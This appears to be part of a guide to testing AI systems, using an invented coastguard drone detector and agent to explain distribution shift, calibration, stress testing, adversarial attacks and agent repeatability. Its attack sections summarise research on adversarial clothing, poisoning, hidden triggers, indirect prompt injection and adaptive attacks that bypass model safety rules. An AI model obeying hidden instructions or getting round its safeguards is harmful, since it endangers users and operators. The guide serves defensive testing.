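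**Changed relation between input and outcome**, or concept shift, means that p(y | x) changes. Suppose small orange floats off one of the stations used to be fishing markers, but open-water swimmers start to tow similar floats, which sometimes hide their heads from the camera. The same image now often means that a person is in the water. Comparing new images with old ones cannot reveal this change because they look the same, so the coastguard has to find out whether anyone was in the water.

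Real changes usually mix these types, and some build up slowly once a system is in service, so systems need monitoring as well as testing.

### Finding where the requirement fails

The tester starts by listing plausible changes in conditions. Pilots, lifeboat crews and camera technicians will know many of them, such as haze, wind, low sun, salt on the lens and a drone that flies too high. *Measuring Robustness*, another of the training cards produced with Dstl, recommends stress tests with degraded inputs, environmental noise and ambiguous conditions.

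Testers then vary the conditions one at a time, and afterwards in combination. Five conditions with four levels each make 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test in flight. A well-chosen set of 16 can include every pairing of levels from any two conditions, though it can miss a failure that occurs only under a particular combination of three.

A computer can add haze to recorded images. Suppose the coastguard has 1,000 independent scenes from clear days with a light wind, and another 1,000 from clear days at force 6, and adds haze in steps. These are its invented results:

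| Visibility | People missed of 1,000, light wind | People missed of 1,000, force 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 5 | 8 |
| 5 km | 5 | 10 |
| 3 km | 6 | 19 |
| 2 km | 8 | 42 |
| 1 km | 31 | 170 |

A plot of either column against visibility is a stress curve. The coastguard allows 12 misses in 1,000 scenes. In a light wind, the detector passes at visibilities down to 2 km, the limit of its operating conditions, and it also passes at force 6 in clear air. But at force 6 with 2 km visibility, it misses 42 people, although both values are within the listed conditions. Haze alone added three misses and wind alone added three, so a tester who varied only one at a time might have expected about 11 misses with both.

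The detector could still meet the overall requirement if hazy, windy days are rare, but a person in the water on such a day would face more than twice the miss rate the coastguard accepted. The coastguard can ask for a better model or exclude the combination of haze and wind from the detector's use. At force 6, the detector passes at 5 km and fails at 3 km, with 19 misses.

Testing at several visibility levels gives a bad detector several chances to pass by luck. To prevent this, the coastguard can fix the order of the tests in advance, from clear air to thick haze, and stop at the first failure. For each wind strength, the risk of approving any visibility level at which the true miss rate is above 2% then stays at 5%.

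The steepness of the curve also matters, because staff who judge visibility by eye can easily be wrong by half a kilometre, and misses roughly quadruple between 2 km and 1 km in both winds. The handover should therefore come some way before the point of failure. A detector with slightly more misses in clear air but a flatter curve might be the safer purchase.

Artificial haze may be easier or harder for the detector than real haze. A few real flights on hazy days would show whether the curve is about right. Researchers can alter real records to represent events that nobody can stage. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to search for small changes in starting conditions that would turn Hurricane Fiona west. The real storm moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered storm followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in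 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals (hPa) lower. They found similar alterations for four other hurricanes. Such storms could fill gaps in a test, but their plausibility depends on the weather model.

Once conditions are bad enough for the system to fail, the tester checks the handover. *Measuring Robustness* gives two examples of a suitable response, switching to a predefined safe mode and referring to human operators. The coastguard should fly the drone in 1 km visibility and record how often the warning appears and how long a lookout takes to start watching the pictures. If that takes 20 minutes, a drone flying at 15 metres a second will cover 18 kilometres of water with nobody watching. The tester should also count unnecessary warnings in good conditions.

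### Whether the scores mean what they seem to mean

A duty officer who sees a score of 0.9 will probably read it as a 90% chance that somebody is in the water. This is correct only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that for every score s, a share s of the images with that score show a person:

P(y = person | score = s) = s

Calibration alone does not make a detector useful. If 0.02% of all images show a person, a detector that gives every image a score of 0.0002 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish images that show a person from those that don't. A useful detector also gives high scores to some images and low scores to others.

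Calibration can fail even when only the frequency of outcomes changes. Suppose the developers calibrate the detector on the original test images, of which 2% show a person. At sea, 50 people a year appear in three images each, so 150 of 730,000 images show a person, or about 0.02%. The odds that an image shows a person are about 99 times lower than in the test, and the odds for each score fall by the same factor. A score of 0.5, which meant even odds in the test, now means odds of 1 to 99, so only about 1% of images with that score show a person. The developers can correct the scores if they know both frequencies. Without this correction, an officer who has been told that 0.5 means "as likely as not" will soon stop believing the system.

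A system can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated in the rare cases that matter most. Weather forecasters check for this by comparing how often extreme events occur with how often the forecasts implied they would. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for temperatures over land in 2022. After a standard statistical correction, the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) looked well calibrated over all temperatures, but heat records occurred only 72% as often as these forecasts implied. Without the correction, records occurred 48% more often than forecast. For two AI models, records occurred between 94% and 97% as often as forecast.

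The coastguard should therefore check calibration separately in haze, in high wind and for dark clothing.

### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention

A system abstains when it gives no answer and passes the case to a person. Abstaining on images with middling scores would have the same effect as lowering the detector's alarm threshold, because an officer already looks at every alarm. Abstention helps only if it uses information other than the score, such as how unfamiliar the image is.

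The easiest checks use sources outside the model, such as a clock to show that the sun has set or a weather station to measure the wind. For other kinds of unfamiliarity, developers can compare the model's internal numbers for a new image with those for the training images and flag any image that is far from all of them. They can also train several detectors and look for disagreement among them, which can reveal problems that don't show up in a single confidence score, as in the experiments of Attri and Guth. All these methods can fail. For example, someone floating under a white towel may look so much like foam that the system treats the image as a familiar view of empty sea.

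Suppose the coastguard collects 1,000 scenes in all weathers, including some outside the operating conditions, and ranks them by how unfamiliar they are. The detector refers the least familiar scenes to a lookout and handles the rest itself. The last column shows the results if lookouts miss 7% of the people in the scenes they receive, the same rate as before.

| Scenes referred | Scenes answered | Missed by detector | Detector's miss rate | Missed in total |
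|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | 60 |
| 50 | 950 | 38 | 4.0% | 41 or 42 |
| 100 | 900 | 22 | 2.4% | 29 |
| 200 | 800 | 8 | 1.0% | 22 |
| 400 | 600 | 5 | 0.8% | 33 |

The detector's own miss rate falls with every step, so a supplier could make it look better by referring more scenes. The total stops falling once the coastguard has referred 200 scenes. In the next 200, lookouts miss 14 people, while the detector would have missed three. Referring a group of scenes makes sense only if people do better on them than the detector.

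Lookouts probably do worse in fog too. If they missed 20% of the people in the referred scenes, referring 100 scenes would be the best choice in the table, with 42 people missed in total. The coastguard needs to measure its lookouts on the unfamiliar scenes and confirm the chosen cut-off on fresh scenes.

### An experiment with storms missing from the training data

Unfamiliar inputs are most dangerous when the system gives a wrong answer with no sign of trouble. This happened in a controlled experiment on weather forecasting. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on data with only weaker storms could forecast much stronger ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

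Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, a model that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then repeats the step. The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations and a physical model. Tropical cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower, so the researchers used pressure to decide which data to remove. They made five versions of the training data and trained five models on each, with different random starting values.

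| Training data | Result on Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good forecasts, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| All moments with tropical pressure below 988 hPa removed, also about a quarter | Failure to forecast the strongest phase |
| Strong storms removed in the Western Pacific only | Some skill on storms there |
| Strong storms removed in the North Atlantic only | Some skill on storms there |

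The control model, trained with a random quarter of the data removed, did as well as the model trained on all the data. Having less data therefore cannot explain why the models trained without any strong tropical storms failed.

Sun and colleagues tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5, the highest class. For each storm, they ran every model from 51 slightly different starting states. One storm was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours in 2023. Almost all forecasts for Lee from models trained with strong storms reached Category 5. In every forecast from models trained without them, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days. When the forecasts began in a storm's strong phase, the models trained without strong storms predicted that it would weaken, as if returning it to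 the range in their training data.

A forecaster using those models would have expected a Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong. Comparing forecasts would not have revealed the error for Hurricane Lee, because they all agreed that the storm would weaken. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem either, because the models trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest cyclones.

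The models transferred some of what they learned from strong storms in other oceans, even though their inputs carry implicit information about location. Models trained without strong Western Pacific storms still forecast intensification for every Western Pacific storm in the test, and the corresponding North Atlantic models did the same in their region. Many of these forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of 13 Western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as the models trained on all the data.

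The failed models' training data contained plenty of strong storms from outside the tropics, with central pressures as low as those of tropical cyclones, but these did not help. Such storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently. An input can therefore be within the training range on one measurement and still differ from the training data overall. In the coastguard's case, images of dark seals would be a poor substitute for images of people in dark wetsuits, even if the pixels were equally dark.

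Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical balance between wind and pressure near the storm's centre. None of the versions they checked reproduced it, including the one trained on all the data, so missing examples explain the forecasting failure better than missing physics does.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect similar limits in other AI weather models because they learn in a similar way, but they did not test any. Training 25 models, each for a week on four processors, already took a lot of computing. A coastguard could ask its supplier for an experiment of this kind that needs less computing: remove all dark wetsuits from the training images, retrain, and test the new detector on dark wetsuits. A second version could remove them only from one station's images. The results would give some idea of how the detector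 handles clothing that nobody thought to include.

### Later results and the practice of forecasting services

Models have improved since then, but researchers disagree about how to measure their performance. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) compared forecasts from six AI models and three physics-based models, made 10 to 15 days ahead. The AI models generally had smaller average errors, but their forecasts were too smooth and underestimated local heat extremes. ECMWF's physics-based model predicted more of the extremes than any of the AI models.

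Zhang and colleagues found in April 2026 that physics-based models are better than machine learning models at forecasting record-breaking weather. Wessel and colleagues dispute this finding and think that many such comparisons are unfair. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is nearly always milder than the worst of them. If tomorrow has equal chances of 30 and 40 degrees, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 35, while a single run of a physics-based model gives one possible outcome, which may be 40. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared sets of forecasts, called ensembles, which represent the range of possible outcomes. Between 39 and 45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for Google's machine learning model, WeatherNext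 2.

This does not contradict the storm experiment, because Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the maximum for that place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017. A record April temperature in Scotland may be ordinary in Spain, and the models trained on data from both places. Sun and colleagues had found that examples from elsewhere can help if the underlying process is similar.

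Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for tropical cyclone positions than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. However, it tended to underestimate the strongest winds. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, addressed the same weakness in AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, by training a second model on its errors from 2016 to 2024. In tests on the 2025 storms, the correction reduced the average underestimate of wind speed from almost 29 knots to about 2 knots, but it still underestimated the peak of some storms that intensified rapidly.

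According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), its cyclone model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict Hurricane Melissa's rapid intensification and landfall in Jamaica in 2025. The developers had trained the model on nearly 5,000 past storms. Such results show that learned models can forecast dangerous storms when the training data contain comparable ones. No one in these later studies removed the strong storms from the training data and repeated the test, so the studies don't show how well a newer model would forecast a storm unlike any on record.

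Forecasting services run AI models alongside physics-based ones. ECMWF began running AIFS this way in February 2025 (ECMWF, 2025), and a second version followed on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). Its stated aim in *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) is to combine the strengths of both approaches, not to replace physical modelling. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, runs an AI model, an AI ensemble and a hybrid ensemble that combines AI with physics. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that the first version forecast cyclone tracks better than its predecessor but cyclone intensity worse, a weakness NOAA plans to address.

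Running both the AI model and the physics-based model is sensible given the evidence, because the physics-based model does not depend on past examples of similar storms. But this works only if forecasters know which model to trust for which question. A forecaster who has seen the AI model predict storm tracks better than the older model all season may also trust it on intensity, where it may be weaker. Similarly, lookouts who have seen the detector work well all summer could trust it too much in the first winter gale.

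### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two models trained on the same data can perform differently under changed conditions. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, called this problem underspecification. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies had almost identical accuracy on the ordinary test, but differed much more when the pictures were pixelated or had low contrast. The same happened with networks for detecting diabetic eye disease when the images came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

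This happens because many settings of the parameters fit the training images equally well, as described at the start. If most volunteers wear lifejackets, the ordinary test cannot distinguish a copy of the detector that relies on heads from one that relies on lifejackets, and the coastguard gets one or the other by chance.

Small choices in training can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, ECMWF compared versions of its AI model. One version, trained further on its own successive forecasts, predicted storm tracks well but greatly underestimated intensity. Another version, without this extra training, kept most of the improvement in tracks and forecast intensity about as well as the physics-based model. A buyer who compared only the track forecasts would have had little reason to prefer the second version.

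Ordinary accuracy is still informative when the change is mild, as the stable ranking of models on the new ImageNet photographs showed. It is a poor guide when the training data lack a whole kind of case, as in the storm experiment, or when the cases of interest are too rare to affect the average much. Chalumeau and colleagues note that cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's error at those points started at the global average and then doubled, its global error would rise by only 0.5%. In their tests, GenCast, another of Google's models, was only about 1% better than NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 on a global score, but 3 to 5% better around cyclones. Even the cyclone score was incomplete, because it did not show that GenCast underestimated peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did for roughly the first six days.

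If the supplier retrains the detector, the coastguard should test it on flights in haze and high wind, even if its score on the ordinary test is unchanged. The coastguard can also ask for several copies trained from different starting values. If their results under stress vary widely, important behaviour depends on the starting values because the training data don't determine it. If the coastguard picks the copy with the best results, it needs new images to measure that copy's performance accurately.

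## Testing under attack

Attackers can look for cases on which a system fails and then create them. Haze and high wind also make the detector's task harder, but they occur regardless of its weaknesses. The failure rate on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to performance under attack.

Suppose one clothing pattern in a million makes the detector miss anyone who wears it. If the 50 people who come into view each year wore random patterns, a failing one would appear about once in 20,000 years, and a test with 1,000 volunteers would almost certainly not include it. But a smuggler who found such a pattern could print it on lifejackets so that passengers could swim ashore unnoticed. Its rarity would then no longer protect anyone, and if the boat sank on the way, no alarm would sound for any of the passengers.

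An ordinary test estimates an average over the images that real use produces. An attacker wants the worst case, which Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, a study of car detection in aerial images, write as

max L(f(x + δ), y), for δ in Δ

Here x is the image, y the right answer, f the model and L the loss. The attacker picks the change δ from Δ, the set of changes they can make. An attacker with a copy of the model can search much faster than by guessing, because they can calculate which changes to the image would increase the loss, just as training calculates which changes to the parameters would reduce it.

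### The main kinds of attack

NIST's guide *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. All the attacks in the table breach security, and the last column shows which other safety property fails.

| Attack | Example at the coastguard | Other property that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | A printed pattern hides its wearer | Robustness |
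| Poisoned training data | Somebody adds many wrongly labelled images | Accuracy |
| Hidden trigger | Doctored training images teach the detector to ignore anyone beside a certain symbol | Reliability |
| Hidden instructions | Text in an email makes a language model mark a distress report as resolved | Robustness |
| Theft | Somebody copies the model, or reconstructs training images from its answers | None directly |
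| Tampering | An intruder raises the alarm threshold | Accuracy |

The assignments are debatable. The risk guideline in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) lists reliability among the measures for altered inputs and robustness among those for theft. As with dusk, the line between robustness and reliability also depends on which conditions the coastguard's requirement covers.

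Ordinary tests usually reveal poisoning that damages the whole model, but not a hidden trigger, because a verification team has no reason to photograph the symbol that sets it off. Cleaning the training data helps most when the attacker has doctored a large share of it. Vassilev and colleagues also cite theoretical work on triggers that nobody could detect by inspecting the model. In October 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests poisoning may be easier than previously believed. The coastguard should therefore ask where the supplier's images and the general model underneath the detector came from.

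Theft leaves the detector working as before, but it gives the thief a copy on which to practise other attacks.

### Stating what the attacker knows and can do

A claim that a system "resists attack" means little until the tester specifies the attacker. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) gives a useful example of how to do this. Its attacker wants to lower a detector's scores for a car, knows everything about the detector, and can place printed patterns on or around the car.

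The coastguard could define its attacker as someone who wants to keep one swimmer from triggering an alarm, chooses the swimmer's clothing and equipment, and cannot touch the drone or the server. It must also decide what the attacker knows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who have the whole model, those who can submit inputs and see its scores, and those who see only its final answers. Testing against the best-informed attacker is prudent, since designs leak and staff change jobs. Attackers with less access can often succeed too. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods can fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, so the coastguard should limit who can submit images to the product and log who does.

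Testers should also try crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial system for detecting fraudulent web pages. Researchers found 100 evasive pages among 4,600 that the system had marked as uncertain. The fraudsters had used tricks such as cropping and blurring rather than calculations with a model.

How much testing is enough depends on the use. *Measuring Security*, another of the cards produced with Dstl, recommends protection in proportion to the risk and accepts that absolute security may be impossible. The Australian Government standard says agencies "must" carry out stress tests and fault injection but "should" carry out adversarial testing. For a system that somebody has a motive to defeat, it seems that adversarial testing should have the stronger requirement instead.

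### Attacks adapted to the defence

Developers often test a defence with attacks that predate it. Real attackers can study the defence first, so it can perform far worse against them than it did in testing.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment to the coastguard's problem in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. They filmed two people turning around in patterned shirts and trousers, then counted the frames in which a detector missed the person. The undefended detector missed them in 96% of frames. With the same clothes, the rate was only 5.5% for a detector hardened by adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly create altered images that fool the model and train it on them with the right labels.

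When the researchers designed new clothes against the hardened detector, it missed the person in 77% of frames, up from 5.5%. A buyer who saw only the earlier result might wrongly think the problem was nearly solved. Another set of clothes, designed against three detectors together, beat all nine defences in the study, with the person undetected in at least about 65% of frames. The percentages are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that the tests used roughly 128 frames of the same two people, so the exact figures are uncertain. The small sample is unlikely to explain the rise from 5.5% to 77%, since the same two people appeared in both tests.

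Wang and colleagues found a defence, ARMOR, that held up better. They measured the detector's average confidence that a car was present, with 0.5 as the usual threshold for detection. For an ordinary detector trained on images from the site, a pattern designed against a different model cut average confidence from 0.96 to 0.36, and one designed against the detector itself cut it to 0.14. With ARMOR, average confidence was 0.92 without an attack, 0.73 under the first kind of attack and 0.62 under the second. They then varied the attack, as testers should, and the strongest version brought ARMOR down to 0.48, which is far better than 0.14 but just under the threshold.

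Some favourable results cover only attackers who have not adapted to the defence. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports that a defence raised a recent detector's average precision, a score combining missed objects and false detections, from 72.74% to 89.24% under the same attack.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop users from extracting harmful answers, and others to stop instructions hidden in documents or emails from taking over the model. For most of the defences, the attack success rates reported earlier were near zero. Using adapted attacks and plenty of computing power, the researchers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% with a standard set of attacks to 96% with the adapted ones. These figures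 show what a determined attacker can achieve, not how often a casual one succeeds, and Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attempts.

The problem also affects defences against the theft of training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that such defences looked private under fixed attacks, but simple adaptations of those attacks reconstructed substantially more of the data. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains that standard automated tests severely overestimate defences that give the model spare "dummy" answers. The automated attack pushes the input towards a dummy answer and counts this as a success, although it does the defender no harm, so it never finds the changes that would do harm.

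### Outsiders, effort and the whole system

Developers are well placed to know where a defence is weak, but they have little incentive to spend weeks breaking it. The coastguard should give outsiders the details of the defence and pay them to try to break it. On a subset of the cases in Nasr and colleagues' study, automated search succeeded in 69%, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

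*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports the results of a larger public competition. Participants hid instructions in material that AI agents would read while using tools, writing code or operating a computer. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attack.

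An attacker who can keep trying may succeed even at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt. If attempts were independent, 600 of them would give a 95% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.95. How many attempts an attacker gets depends on the system around the model, for example on whether staff notice the early attempts. Organisers have also repeated the competition, because attacks and models both change. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

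A test report should therefore record the testers' access, hours, queries and failed attempts for each attack. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time the Institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system remained vulnerable, so a record of only success or failure would have shown no progress. But such figures can go out of date quickly. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that finds general bypasses even for the best-defended systems, and a search that took an expert hours may take much less effort once a program can do it.

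An attacker faces the whole system, and the model is only one part of it. In Woo and Lee's study, the arrangement of patterns that worked best in simulation was not the best outdoors. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the defence that did best in simulation against clothes designed to fool three detectors came fifth of nine with real clothing. The coastguard should therefore fly the actual drone over volunteers in the water wearing patterned lifejackets. The system may do better than the model alone, because each person appears in several images and a pattern that works from one angle can fail from another. The trial may also reveal weaknesses that no image test would, such as an officer who stops checking alarms after an attacker sets off false ones with fifty floating decoys.

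Limiting what a successful attack can do gives some protection. Vassilev and colleagues note that designers can assume hidden instructions will sometimes work, and restrict the permissions of any model that reads untrusted material. If the coastguard's language model can summarise a distress report but cannot close it, hidden instructions in an email cannot make the model call off a search.

### Guarantees and unsuccessful attacks

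For some models, researchers can prove that no change up to a certain size will alter the answer for a given image:

f(x + δ) = f(x), for every δ of size R or less

One method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the model's most common answer. With two possible answers, a formula that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 gives the range as

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

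where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that produce the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and p is 99%, then R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three numbers by 1 each, which gives √3, or about 1.73. The guarantee therefore covers any sufficiently faint alteration spread over the whole picture, but not one fully changed pixel or anything larger, such as a lifejacket. It also covers only whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is correct. If the detector has missed a swimmer in the original image, it will also miss the swimmer under every alteration the guarantee covers.

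Guarantees against printed patterns are rare in object detection. Wang and colleagues point out that smoothing can require running the model thousands of times per image, and that ObjectSeeker, a method designed for patches, fails when the patches are large or numerous. *AdROD* (2026) found ObjectSeeker less effective against patches that overlap the object, as a pattern on clothing would. Other methods verify a network by formal proof, but they are hard to apply to large models.

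Without a proof, the coastguard has only a record of failed attacks. If a team spends six weeks trying to hide a swimmer and never succeeds, this shows that one team failed with a particular budget and level of access. The rule of three does not give a failure rate here, because the team's attempts are not a random sample of future attacks. Vassilev and colleagues still think such testing is worthwhile, since it can close off many routes of attack and make the rest take more effort than some attackers will spend. They advise organisations not to rely on it alone where the stakes are high.

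### Whether resistance to attack costs accuracy

Vassilev and colleagues describe the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack as inherent. One explanation is that models learn features that predict well on ordinary images but are easy to manipulate. A detector that relies partly on the colour of lifejackets may find more people on a normal day than one that ignores colour, but it may also be easier to fool. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by up to 20%.

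The ARMOR results suggest that defending a model against attack need not lower its confidence on ordinary images by much. ARMOR blacks out the background in training images and puts random patches on the cars, which pushes the model to rely on the cars themselves. Confidence on ordinary images fell only from 0.96 to 0.92. The random patches alone did not lower confidence on ordinary images, and they raised confidence under the adapted attack from 0.14 to 0.25.

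Both sides may be right about different attackers. Resisting every possible small change to every pixel is harder than resisting a printed patch on an object, so developers who only need to resist patches may be able to give up less accuracy. Many existing models may also be less accurate and less robust than they could be, in which case developers could improve one without reducing the other.

However, averages can hide conditions in which hardening makes a detector perform worse. With motion blur and no attack, ARMOR's confidence was 0.65, against 0.95 for the ordinary detector. Zhang and colleagues' hardened detector did worse at longer distances, probably because it was weaker on small objects. A coastguard drone has to deal with both blur and small objects, so the coastguard should repeat its ordinary tests and its stress tests on any hardened detector.

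Suppose it does so, and has to choose between two products. The standard detector misses 1% of people in ordinary clothing and 90% of those in patterned lifejackets. The hardened one misses 1.8% and 40%. If a is the share of people who wear the pattern, the hardened detector misses fewer people overall when

0.018(1 − a) + 0.40a < 0.01(1 − a) + 0.90a

which holds once a exceeds about 1.6%. With 50 people in view each year, that is four people in five years. The coastguard can't read this share from its patrol logs, because it depends on what smugglers decide to do, and a single boat could carry thirty people in the same lifejackets.

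## Testing language models and agents for repeatable behaviour

The coastguard's detector gives the same image the same score every time, so a tester needs to run each image only once. One run is no longer enough when a system writes text or takes actions. Suppose the coastguard also buys an agent, which is a language model connected to software tools. When a distress report arrives by email or web form, the agent reads it, looks up the tide and the boat's registration, fills in an incident record and alerts the nearest station. (The agent and its figures are invented, like the detector.)

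A language model writes one short piece of text at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely piece. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, explains why two runs can differ even then. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. If two pieces of text are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one is picked, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice.

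Errors also accumulate over a long task. Suppose the agent needs 20 steps to handle a report and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one, it will handle only 82% of reports correctly.

Reports of the same emergency also need the same response however they are worded, but nobody can test every possible wording. For example, one person might write "paddleboarder overdue" and another "my brother went out on his board at four and isn't back".

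### Success at least once and success every time

To measure this variation, testers run each task several times. Researchers use two measures with confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all k runs succeed. If a task has a probability p of success and the runs are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

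chance of success on every run = pᵏ

and the tester averages the result over all tasks. Pass@k suits work where somebody can easily recognise a good attempt, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check. The coastguard gets one attempt at each distress report, so a high pass@k would be little comfort.

Two agents can both be 90% accurate but differ in repeatability. An erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every run of every task, while a steady agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%.

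| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five runs | 99.999% | 90% |
| Success on all five runs | 59% | 90% |
| True outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |
| Average estimate of consistency from five runs | 0.71 | 1 |

The steady agent is easier to manage. Testers can find out which reports it mishandles, perhaps those written in Welsh, and send them to an officer instead. The erratic agent could fail on any report, but the coastguard can correct more of its errors by repetition. If the agent's only decision is whether to alert a station, the coastguard could run it five times and follow the majority, which would be right 99.1% of the time. The steady agent would stay at 90%. Voting works only if the erratic agent's errors are independent and the vote comes before the agent acts.

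The outcome consistency in the table is a measure that Rabanser and colleagues use:

C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The erratic agent's probability of success, p, is 0.9 on every task, so C is 0.8², or 0.64.

The tester has to estimate p from a few runs, which makes agents look steadier than they are. In five runs per task, the erratic agent succeeds every time on 59% of tasks by luck, and each scores a perfect 1. On another 33% it succeeds four times out of five, which scores 0.36, and nearly all the rest score 0.04. The average is about 0.71. In general, an estimate from k runs averages C + (1 − C)/k, so even an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 on five runs instead of its true score of 0. A tester can remove the bias by multiplying the estimate by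 k, subtracting 1 and dividing by k − 1.

### Which differences count

Two runs of an agent may word an incident record differently and both be right, so the tester has to decide which differences matter. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks, defines AI reliability as "consistently adhering to behavioral rules across varied circumstances". Under this definition, the wording can vary as long as the agent keeps to the rules.

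MLCommons arranges the rules in five groups: functionality, data protection, product safety, "frontier safety" (which covers help with weapons and hacking) and psychosocial limits. It wants each group tested in normal use and under attack. For the coastguard, a functional rule might be to alert a station whenever somebody may be in danger, and a data protection rule might be never to give out a caller's phone number. The tester would check both rules with ordinary reports and with reports that contain hidden instructions.

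The coastguard needs a separate result for each rule, because an agent that ignored every report would still protect every caller's phone number. MLCommons' definition is broader than consistent performance under stated conditions of use, because it includes attackers, and it has no pass mark. MLCommons asks whether 80% would be reliable enough for a life-critical system and leaves the answer to whoever manages the risk.

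### The Princeton study of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured the repeatability of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026 and include GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics |
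|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after faults in the tools, changes in data formats or rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination, meaning whether successes get higher confidence than failures; and the Brier score, which combines the two |
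| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The study used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks in which an agent browses the web, handles files and reasons in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline, using a database of bookings to help simulated customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept the remaining 26.

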